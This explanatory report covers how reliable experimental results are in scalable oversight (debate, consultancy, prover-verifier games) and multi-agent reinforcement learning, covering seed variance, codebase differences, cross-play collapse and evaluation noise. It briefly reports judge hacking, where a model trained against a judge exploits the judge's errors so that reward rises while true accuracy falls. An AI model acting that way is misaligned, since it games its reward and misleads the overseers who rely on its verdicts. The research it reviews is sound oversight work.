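# How Fragile Are Empirical Results in Scalable Oversight and Multi-Agent Safety Training?

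## What oversight experiments measure and why their numbers vary

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Much of today's training relies on people rating a model's output, which works only while they can tell good output from bad. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the example of a person trying to rate a move by the Go program AlphaGo. They call the field amplified oversight, and they aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood every reason behind the output and could reflect on it without limit. Their main idea is to have AI systems help find faults in the output.

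*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses of such feedback. The feedback can train a model, in which case it should make honesty the most rewarding behaviour, or it can catch a finished model's false statements. The use affects how easily an experiment can be repeated, since repeating a question to a finished model takes only another query, while repeating a training experiment takes another complete training run.

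### Debate, consultancy, prover-verifier games and adversarial training

In debate, two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would lose whenever the opponent could expose it. For example, suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. One debater answers 52, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. The other answers 46 and points out that the first debater counted 15 twice, along with 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. A judge who could not have solved the problem can still check that 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5. In another version, one model proposes an answer and the other only criticises it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these judged formats from an unrelated technique, also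 called debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote.

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer with no opponent, and the judge decides. *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents it as a stand-in for ordinary training on human ratings. Usually a coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right or the wrong answer, though in "open" consultancy the consultant chooses. Random consultancy is a weak baseline because the judge hears the case for the truth only half the time. A debate judge always hears it, so some advantage for debate is close to guaranteed.

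A prover-verifier game trains both a prover, which writes solutions, and a weaker verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In some versions the prover also has to write wrong solutions that look right, which gives the verifier harder examples to learn from. In debate, by contrast, the judge normally stays fixed while the debaters train.

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs or opponents chosen to make it fail. For example, a developer might search for prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, train it to refuse them, and then search again. Shah and colleagues place it under "robust training", which aims to cover situations that the original training data missed.

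### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the training in these experiments is reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a number called the reward. Training shifts the policy, the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does, towards actions that received higher rewards.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) provides a simple example. An agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid, sees only a 5-by-5 patch in front of it, and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. The reward for success at step t is 1 − 0.9t/32, which falls from almost 1 for a quick success to 0.1 at the last step. The reward for failure is 0. A run is one complete training process, here 200,000 steps starting from an untrained network. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices: the network's initial weights, the order of the practice maps, and the random draws that select the agent's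 actions. Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter chooses and the agent does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

In debate training, the model's attempt is an argument, and its reward depends on the judge's verdict. Researchers often train another copy of the model with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. They use that copy's score as an approximate upper bound for comparison.

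Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different results because a policy generates its own training data. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) note in *Projected Distillation* that RLVR has nothing to reinforce on a problem where every attempt fails. So if one run happens to find a correct solution early, it gets a training signal that the other lacks.

### Three measures of success

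Oversight studies report at least three measures of success. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Proposal accuracy is the share of the proposing model's answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. Verdict agreement is the share of proposals that the judge correctly accepts or rejects.

An invented example shows how they can diverge. A model proposes answers to 100 questions, a critic argues against each answer, and a judge accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the judge uses its own answer, which is right a quarter of the time. During training, the proposer gets better at maths, but the critic learns to argue against every answer so forcefully that the judge starts to reject good ones.

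| Out of 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals (proposal accuracy) | 60 | 80 |
| Right proposals accepted | 54 | 40 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 34 | 20 |
| Correct verdicts (verdict agreement) | 88 | 60 |
| Judge's final answers right (judge accuracy) | 64 | 55 |

One paper could report this as a gain of 20 points and another as a loss of 28, and both would be correct. Which number matters depends on what the developer uses the debate for. The results in the right-hand column are acceptable, at least for a while, to a developer who wants a better proposer and will discard the debate afterwards, but not to one who relies on the verdicts.

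The reward is a fourth quantity, and it is a poor guide to the others. A model can learn to win the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the reward of a single model trained against a judge kept rising while its true accuracy peaked and then fell.

Judge accuracy can be high even without oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a model that chooses which answer to argue for and a judge who always believes it. Current models mostly choose the true answer, so this judge scores very well. Sudhir and colleagues propose directly measuring the incentive to argue for the truth with the "agent score difference": the logarithm of the judge's belief in a true answer when a model argues for it, minus the logarithm of the judge's belief in a false answer when a model argues for that. If a judge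 believes truthful advocates with probability 0.8 and lying ones with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For the judge who always believes the model, it is zero, because arguing for the truth brings no advantage. The measure reduces to a form of judge accuracy for debates in which identical debaters speak simultaneously, but not for consultancy, so the researchers consider the usual comparison of debate and consultancy mistaken.

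Some studies convert accuracy into the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between a baseline and an upper reference that a method closes. If judges score 50% unaided, 90% with full information and 70% with a debate, debate recovers half the gap. Because the gap is the denominator, when it is small, a change of a point or two in any of the three scores can change the result substantially.

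### Where the spread in a score comes from

Whichever measure a study picks, it reports an average, and a repetition would give a somewhat different one. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the convenient unit here because the variances of independent sources add up. Suppose an experimenter trains R runs, tests each on the same Q questions, and samples K answers per question from each run. Then:

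> variance of the average score = run variance/R + question variance/Q + run-by-question variance/(RQ) + sampling variance/(RQK)

Reveron-Fonseca uses this formula with maps in place of questions. It comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for test scores and ratings.

Run variance comes from real differences between finished models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Question variance arises because some questions are harder for every run, so a different draw of questions would shift the average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example: a model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right would typically score about five higher or lower on a fresh set of 100, even if it always gave the same answer to the same question. Run-by-question variance is the remaining unevenness, such as when one run does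 well on geometry and another does badly. Sampling variance arises because a language model may answer differently when asked the same question again. When the model is fixed, this report calls the last three together evaluation noise.

Reveron-Fonseca's measurements for one simple agent on the ball-finding task show how the parts trade off. The first four columns of numbers are in squared percentage points.

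| Design | Runs | Maps | Run-by-map | Sampling | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 64 maps, 1 attempt each | 32 | 14.2 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 8.3 points |
| 1 run, 64 maps, 100 attempts each | 32 | 14.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 7.0 points |
| 1 run, 6,400 maps, 1 attempt each | 32 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.7 points |
| 10 runs, 64 maps, 1 attempt each | 3.2 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 points |

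Using a hundred times as many maps would not change the 32, because the run variance is not divided by Q. More questions measure the model from one seed more precisely, but they don't show how a model from another seed would score, and that score can be very different. When Deshmukh and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B, a small language model, by RLVR with three seeds, it solved an average of 17.1% of a set of hard tool-use problems. The standard error across seeds was also 17.1 points, which is what one run at about 51% and two at zero would give. In image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that taking ten times as many samples per run did not narrow the spread between runs. Most papers print error bars computed from the number of questions alone, and these can be narrow while leaving out the larger source of error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between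 training runs was roughly twice the sampling error implied by 1,000 test questions.

Question variance is easier to deal with, because most studies compare two methods rather than try to measure one precisely. Wang uses the analogy of exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends subtracting the two methods' scores question by question, which removes the difficulty they share. For a claim about those particular questions, the shared term cancels completely, so in the last row of the table the 14.2 drops out and each method contributes a standard deviation of only 2.4 points to the comparison. For a claim about new questions, some question variance remains, because one method may be better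 suited than the other to the questions that happened to come up.

An analysis that ignores variation from either random seeds or test examples can make a difference look more certain than it is. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an early language model, training the model 25 times with each. The p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, was 0.005 when the analysis accounted only for variation between seeds and 0.053 when it accounted only for variation between test examples. When it accounted for both, the p-value was 0.132, too high to claim a difference.

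The formula has no term for the judge, which is a serious omission in oversight work. For benchmarks scored by a language model, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) adds a term equal to the variance in how much particular judges favour particular systems, divided by the number of judges. Adding questions does not reduce this term, because a judge that favours one model's confident tone will probably do so throughout the benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also accounts for prompt wording. Its simulations show that conventional 95% intervals contain the true value less and less often as questions are added, because more questions narrow the interval without reducing this kind of error.

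In training experiments, the judge's verdicts also set the reward, so its quirks shape the policy. Scoring the finished model with a panel of better judges will not undo that influence. Only retraining with a different judge would show how much of a result depends on the original judge.

### What it means for a result to hold up

*Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025) cites Goodman and colleagues' distinction between reproducing a study's methods, its results and its inferences.

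In its strictest form, reproducing the methods means getting the same number from the same code and seed. Reveron-Fonseca did this on a laptop, where six repeated runs ended with weights identical to the last bit. This is harder with large models because graphics processors carry out operations in parallel and their rounding errors can vary. An exact match is good evidence that the code and the record of settings are complete, but it doesn't show how much results vary between seeds, because every run uses the same seed.

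A result is reproducible if repeating the experiment with the same recipe and new seeds gives a similar number. How similar depends on the variances above. For the agent in the table, two single-run studies on the same 64 maps could easily differ by ten points even if neither team made a mistake. A repetition of that size would therefore not refute the original result if it failed, and would be only weak confirmation if it succeeded.

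Reproducing the inference means reaching the same conclusion in a different setting, such as with another judge, model family or kind of question. This can fail even when the measured result is reliable. Reveron-Fonseca found that an agent with memory outperformed one without it on 29 of 30 seeds, but most of the advantage disappeared once the memory-free agent could see how many steps had passed, so memory was mostly the wrong explanation. Similarly, debate's lead over random consultancy could appear in every rerun even if much of it comes from the consultant having to defend the wrong answer half the time.

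## Repeated training runs in games and simulated control

Much of what researchers know about run-to-run variation comes from simulated robots and games, where training takes little enough compute to repeat. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and the code they tested is now mostly of historical interest. The results are still relevant because one of the algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), later became a standard way to train language models on human ratings, and because some of the experiments trained enough agents to separate the effects of random seeds, settings and code.

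### Ten runs of one algorithm

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained agents on two tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged figure earns reward for running forwards, and in Hopper, a single leg has to hop without falling over. One algorithm was Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), then a popular method, which limits how far each update can change the policy. Using the best settings they had found, the team trained ten agents that differed only in their random seed, split them at random into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves within each group.

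On Half-Cheetah, the two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. On Hopper, p was 0.18. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) is the better-known source for the Half-Cheetah result and reports the same t statistic to four decimal places. The two teams overlap, so this is probably one experiment reported in both papers, not a replication.

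The low p-value is more likely to come from a flawed test than from bad luck. Both groups of runs used the same training recipe, so there was no real difference to find, and a sound test would give a p-value this low for only about one random split in 600. Islam and colleagues describe another of their t-tests as a comparison of "sample rollouts", which are individual episodes. Episodes from one trained agent are not independent evidence about the algorithm, just as extra test questions are no substitute for extra runs. If they used the same procedure here, the experiment shows that averages of five runs can differ a lot, and also that a test which ignores variance between runs can make a chance difference look like a real effect.

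Five runs was normal or even generous at the time. Henderson and colleagues listed seven earlier papers, of which five averaged their results over three to nine runs and two reported only their best few runs. Reporting only the best runs inflates a score considerably. If runs follow a normal distribution, the best two of five average about 0.8 standard deviations above the true mean. Islam and colleagues noticed that several public codebases included tools to search for the best seed.

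### Network size, activation and codebase

Henderson and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, with five runs for each variant. The scores below are average total rewards per episode on Half-Cheetah, with standard errors across runs. An activation function is the fixed function that each unit in a network applies to its input. Tanh maps the input to a value between −1 and 1, while ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

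| What changed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, policy network size | 64 and 64 units: 2,201 ± 323 | 400 and 300 units: −1,180 ± 444 |
| TRPO, policy activation | tanh: 1,939 ± 140 | ReLU: 3,041 ± 161 |
| DDPG, policy activation | tanh: 5,325 ± 281 | ReLU: 4,198 ± 606 |
| TRPO, codebase | original code: 1,939 ± 140 | OpenAI Baselines: 205 ± 256 |

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), another algorithm of the period, appears to perform better with tanh, but the gap is less than two standard errors of the difference, so five more runs could easily reverse it. The other three gaps are all more than five standard errors.

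With the larger network, each PPO update changed the policy about 33 times as much, by a standard measure of the distance between two policies. A smaller learning rate might have fixed this, but the experiment held everything else at its default, so the network-size result doesn't show that large networks are bad for PPO. Islam and colleagues had found that the same large network did clearly better than two smaller ones on Half-Cheetah, for both TRPO and DDPG. They also found that DDPG did best there with no rescaling of the reward, although earlier papers had recommended multiplying it by 0.1.

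The codebase comparison may be the most troubling, because all the versions are called TRPO. A third implementation, from the rllab library, scored 834 ± 317 on Half-Cheetah. On Hopper, OpenAI Baselines scored 2,828, the original code 2,674 and rllab 1,303, so the version that did worst on Half-Cheetah did at least as well as the others on Hopper. The versions differed in more than programming style. For example, rllab estimated future rewards with a linear function, while the others used a neural network. A reader told only that a new method was compared with TRPO would not know about these differences, and a researcher could make the method look good by picking the weaker baseline, perhaps without realising it.

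The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the task. DDPG scored highest on Half-Cheetah (5,037) and lowest on Hopper (1,632), while TRPO's ranks were the reverse. In a swimming task, an agent could collect a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve would show steady improvement, so someone would have to watch a video to see that it had not learned to swim.

### What separated PPO from TRPO

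Three years later, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined how such code differences had affected comparisons between PPO and TRPO. PPO had replaced TRPO as the usual choice because it was simpler and seemed to score higher.

The two algorithms share most of their steps. Both collect a batch of experience with the current policy and estimate the "advantage" of each action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average action in the same situation. They then make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The estimates are reliable only for policies close to the one that collected the data, so both algorithms are designed to keep the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one.

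They differ in how they do this. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. PPO instead removes the incentive to go too far. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

> min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a certain action 10% of the time. If the action's advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once its probability reaches 12%. If the advantage is negative, it stops improving once the probability falls to 8%.

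Engstrom and colleagues found that the standard PPO code differed from the corresponding TRPO baselines in nine ways besides this clipping, which most people credited for PPO's better scores. The PPO paper barely described these changes or left them out. These code-level choices change how the algorithm learns. For instance, the code divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, rescaled the agent's observations, started the networks from specially scaled weights, and lowered the learning rate during training.

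The team had enough computing power to test four of the nine in all 16 combinations, with five seeds and a search over learning rates for each. The reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate made a clear difference, but the fourth, a form of clipping for the network that predicts future reward, did not.

They then compared both algorithms with and without the extras, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

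| Task | TRPO | TRPO with extras | PPO without extras | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) |
| Hopper | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) |
| Humanoid | 586 (576–596) | 1,030 (979–1,083) | 674 (656–695) | 806 (785–827) |

Standard PPO beat standard TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. The extras help the two algorithms by different amounts, so the share of this lead due to them depends on whether one removes them from PPO or adds them to TRPO. Removing them lowers PPO's score by 111%, 79% and 60% of the lead on the three tasks, and adding them raises TRPO's score by 52%, 90% and 202% of it. All six figures are above 50%, so it is fair to say that the extras account for most of PPO's advantage.

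The comparison slightly favours TRPO. Its upgraded version came from a search over which extras to switch on and included a new one designed for TRPO, whereas PPO kept its standard set. Some of upgraded TRPO's 224-point lead over PPO on Humanoid may come from that additional tuning. The same caveat applies to a version of PPO without clipping, which roughly matched ordinary PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but fell 425 points short on Walker2d, where clipping may well matter.

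The extras also changed how far the policy moved at each update. With them, the KL divergence between successive policies peaked about halfway through a run and then fell, whereas without them it drifted upwards. Clipping alone can't control the size of a step. At the start of each update the new and old policies are identical, so every probability ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The size of the first step therefore depends on the optimiser and its learning rate.

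Eighty agents per estimate is far more than most papers could train. An interval from five runs would be about four times as wide. On Walker2d, the 95% interval for the difference between five PPO runs and five TRPO runs would be roughly ±630 points, which is larger than PPO's lead of 501. A typical study of the period could therefore have missed the lead, and would have been very unlikely to identify its source.

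### A quarter of a million agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, extended this approach to more than 50 choices, training over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from experience collected by the current policy or a very recent version of it.

Varying one choice at a time, as Henderson and colleagues had done, can mislead when choices interact. Drawing all 50 choices at random doesn't work, because almost every combination contains at least one setting that ruins training. So the team sorted the choices into eight themes, such as network architecture or optimiser, and drew random combinations within one theme at a time while holding the other choices at values known to work. They included the learning rate in every theme because they expected it to interact with almost every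 other choice. For each value of a choice, they looked at the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a researcher would get by trying 20 combinations and keeping the best.

The most surprising finding was how much the policy's initial weights mattered. Making the weights in its last layer 100 times smaller, so that the agent's first actions are small and hardly depend on what it observes, was one of the most valuable changes. Smaller weights in that layer improved the Humanoid score by 66%, yet papers rarely mention this choice. Rescaling the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. The learning rate and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, also had strong effects. Rescaling the targets of the network that predicts future reward was essential on Half-Cheetah and Humanoid but significantly harmed performance on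 Walker2d.

Some of these findings conflict with the earlier ones. Henderson and colleagues usually found ReLU or a close variant best, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues found tanh best and ReLU worst. Engstrom and colleagues found that a falling learning rate made a clear difference, but in the larger study it helped very little on most tasks, though it brought a 15% gain on Ant. Engstrom and colleagues also found that a form of reward rescaling helped on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues got a different result there, and suggest the reason may be that they had switched off value clipping, another of PPO's extras.

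These papers may all be correct, because the effect of one setting can depend on the others. An activation function that works best when everything else is at its default may not work best after tuning, and a trick that rescues a badly initialised network may do little for a well-initialised one. "ReLU helps" or "annealing helps" is therefore a claim about the whole set of choices used in the experiment, and copying one setting into a different codebase may not give the same benefit.

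The larger study also suggests that the choice of algorithm matters. With each method's settings drawn at random, PPO's objective beat the alternatives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The study did not compare PPO with TRPO, so this result does not contradict Engstrom and colleagues. Unlike PPO and TRPO, the objectives that did worst had no mechanism for keeping the new policy close to the old one.

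The study provides less evidence about how often runs fail, because the team trained each combination with three seeds and kept the median score to reduce the effect of unlucky seeds. One run in three could collapse and barely change the result. Using the median is reasonable for finding good settings, but a safety researcher may care most about the run that collapsed.

### Moving targets and cycles

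All of these agents learned alone, in simulators that stayed the same throughout training. Debate training, prover-verifier games and some adversarial training involve at least two learners, and each is part of the other's environment.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), notes that when agents learn independently, the environment seems to each of them to keep changing because the other agents' behaviour changes. This weakens any guarantee that training will converge. In a debate, an argument that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one after the opponent learns the rebuttal, even though the question and the judge are the same. A common remedy in cooperative games is to give the agents' shared training process information about the whole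 game that the agents won't have when they act. This often helps, but the agents can still fail to coordinate once each has only its own observations.

When two agents learn together, the random seed can also affect the outcome through their responses to each other. In single-agent training, an early lucky discovery changes the experience the agent collects afterwards. With two learners, it also changes the other agent's experience, and that agent's response changes what the first one learns. This probably makes runs with different seeds drift further apart, though the effect could be small if one strategy dominates all the others.

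In competitive games, play can also cycle. Suppose two agents learn rock-paper-scissors and one starts out playing mostly rock. The other learns to play paper, so the first switches to scissors, the second to rock, and so on. Each change improves play against the current opponent, but neither agent gets better at the game. Their win rates average about one half, as they would for two perfect players.

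Cycling makes the final score depend on when training stops. If the test opponent always plays scissors, an agent saved during its rock phase wins every game, and the same agent saved later, during its paper phase, loses every game. Two seeds that cycle at different speeds could therefore look like a success and a failure. A researcher who saves only the last checkpoint can't distinguish cycling from an ordinary difference between seeds. Testing several checkpoints from each run, against one another and against a fixed set of opponents, would reveal the cycling.

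When self-play converges in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it reaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the game has several equilibria, a player from one can face a player from another and still get the same expected result. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, so players from two successful training runs can fail to work together.

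### Runs that can't work together

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together learn to pick the same one of the nine and score 1, but which one they pick depends on the random seed. Agents from different runs therefore match only one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but ordinary training together would never lead them to it.

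The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time. In self-play, where each agent played with the partner it had trained with, they averaged 23.97 points. In cross-play, where agents from different runs played together, they averaged 2.52. The agents had invented private codes during training. For example, an agent would name a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run would take this as an instruction to play the second.

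The whole collapse can't be attributed to the seed, because most pairs of agents also differed in network design. The 12 agents had four designs, with three seeds for each. Hu and colleagues also tested a previously published agent, which scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. They had chosen that agent for its good cross-play, so 20.99 is higher than a typical agent would score. The typical score when only the seed differs probably lies between 20.99 and the collapsed score of the 12 agents.

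Their remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the colours differently for each player during training, so that a code based on a particular colour no longer works. It raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Also training the agents to predict whether their own cards are playable brought the cross-play score to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with the best of these agents, against 9.15 with the published self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

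Good cross-play can come with lower self-play scores. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The basic form of the paper's own method, which avoids conventions altogether, scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on which of the two scores is reported.

Provers and verifiers face a similar risk. An honest prover and its verifier both do well when the verifier accepts a correct solution, so they could come to rely on a quirk of wording that no other verifier would recognise. The verifier's accuracy with its own prover would not reveal this, but testing it with provers from other runs might.

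### One setting can reorder the methods

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that poor cross-play in Hanabi depended largely on the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training encourages an agent to keep its choices random. For several years, researchers had treated poor cross-play as a problem that needed special algorithms. The team trained each agent with ordinary PPO, using four seeds per setting for two to four players. They used a coefficient of 0.01 and then 0.05 (0.08 for five players, with five seeds). After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

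| Players | Self-play, low coefficient | Cross-play, low coefficient | Self-play, high coefficient | Cross-play, high coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A private code works only if the partner follows it reliably. When partners often act at random, agents do better by choosing actions that make sense without the code. Forkel and colleagues proved that in an idealised setting, where the agents' policies are lookup tables and training follows the exact gradient, every run ends at the same policy whatever its starting point, provided the coefficient is high enough.

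With two players, plain PPO scored 15.45 at the low setting, well below the best specialised algorithm's 24.30. At the high setting it scored slightly above that algorithm, making it the best method tested. The team had picked 0.05 because it did best in an earlier search, so they trained four new seeds at that value to keep a lucky search result from inflating the reported score. Anyone who tuned PPO by self-play alone would have seen almost no difference between the two settings and would probably have chosen the lower one.

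The remedy doesn't work in every game. In Yokai, another cooperative memory game, cross-play caught up with self-play only when the coefficient was too high for the agents to learn to play well. So the result is strong evidence that earlier comparisons underrated PPO in Hanabi, but weaker evidence about cooperative games in general.

Smaller differences in tuning and code can also affect comparisons. Gorsane and colleagues cite work by Jian Hu and others showing that the choice of optimiser, the schedule for trying random actions and the number of game copies running in parallel can significantly affect cooperative algorithms.

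In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new seed in the same code is a good enough stand-in for an independent team's version, using Other-Play in Yokai. They built 22 versions of the training code, varying details such as the type of network, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Among the other 11, pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so a loss of a few tenths of a point remains possible, but not a collapse like the one in Hanabi.

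This is encouraging for anyone who can run new seeds but can't completely rewrite the code, though it applies only to code that works. Half of the versions failed the basic test, and an outside team reproducing the method from its description could easily end up with one of those. The study also covers only one game and one training method.

Cross-play scores also need careful error bars. Eight runs can form 28 pairs, but the 28 scores are not independent, because one weak agent lowers seven of them at once. When estimating uncertainty, Wolski and colleagues avoided this problem by using each seed in only one pairing within a version.

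### How many runs multi-agent papers report

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. The number of training runs varied, but five was the most common, used in about 42% of papers that tested on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of battle scenarios, and about 35% of those that used the next most popular benchmark. Roughly 40% of the 2021 papers included no test of whether removing or replacing a component of the method mattered. Such tests had become more common over the years, and most of the early papers had none.

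Published scores for the same method often differed. Papers reported very different win rates on the same StarCraft map for QMIX, the most used algorithm in the survey. Some of the variation came from differences in game version and training length. But papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they reported, still got different results.

The choice of maps alone could change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed public data from the benchmark's creators, who had trained four algorithms five times on each of 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX clearly beat an older method called VDN. Gorsane's team then picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common mix in published papers. On those six, the two methods had the same final performance, and VDN learned faster. More seeds would not have prevented this, because both analyses used the same runs. Gorsane's team recommends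 that benchmark designers fix the set of maps in advance and that researchers train ten runs of each method, a number taken from Agarwal and colleagues' work on single-agent learning. Colas and colleagues had already applied power analysis to choosing the number of seeds.

In newer studies, the number of runs still depends heavily on how much computing time each run takes. Wolski and colleagues used eight seeds per version because one seed took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. Forkel and colleagues trained 48 seeds per setting in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but only four in Hanabi, where a single two-player run took more than 40 hours. Those four were probably enough at the high entropy setting, because the standard error of their cross-play score was 0.02 points. At the low entropy setting, the standard error was 1.89 points, so another four runs could plausibly have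 averaged anywhere from 12 to 19 points.

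## Repeated training runs in language models

Reinforcement learning may give steadier results with language models than with the randomly initialised agents of the last section, because a language model can already write sensible answers when this training starts. A simulated robot with an unlucky seed may never learn to walk, whereas a pretrained model usually solves some of its practice problems on the first attempt. Developers also typically keep the learning rate low enough that the model stays close to where it started.

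Repeating a training run takes a lot of computation. In one of the studies below, a single run took about 44 hours on 256 high-end graphics processors. Researchers therefore know more about how one model's score varies between tests than about how models vary between training runs.

### Twenty tests of the same model

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeated tests 20 times on each of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, without training any of them. The models choose their words partly at random, so their answers differed between repetitions. One test was AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition with 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

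The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repetitions. Fifteen points is too high for a standard deviation on AIME, which has 30 questions. Even a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, if its answers were independent. The paper's results table lists values up to 8.9 on this test, mostly between 3 and 7, so the 15 is probably a gap between high and low scores. A standard deviation of 5 is still large, because a model that averages 30% would often score 25% or 35% in a single test.

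All of this variation is evaluation noise, and averaging ten evaluations reduces a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations for tests this small, while published papers had used between one and 64. Repeating the evaluation any number of times does not measure the differences between training runs.

Switching off random word choice doesn't remove all the noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B answer 200 maths problems twice, always taking the most probable next word. Sixteen answers changed between right and wrong when the server handled 64 requests at once, and four changed when it handled one at a time.

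The settings that control how a model picks its words also affect its average score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing a related setting, which restricts the choice to the most likely words, moved it by up to 8. Such changes can even reverse a conclusion. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that seemed to gain 16.7 points from training when tested by always taking the most probable word, but to lose 23.6 points when tested with its "thinking" mode on.

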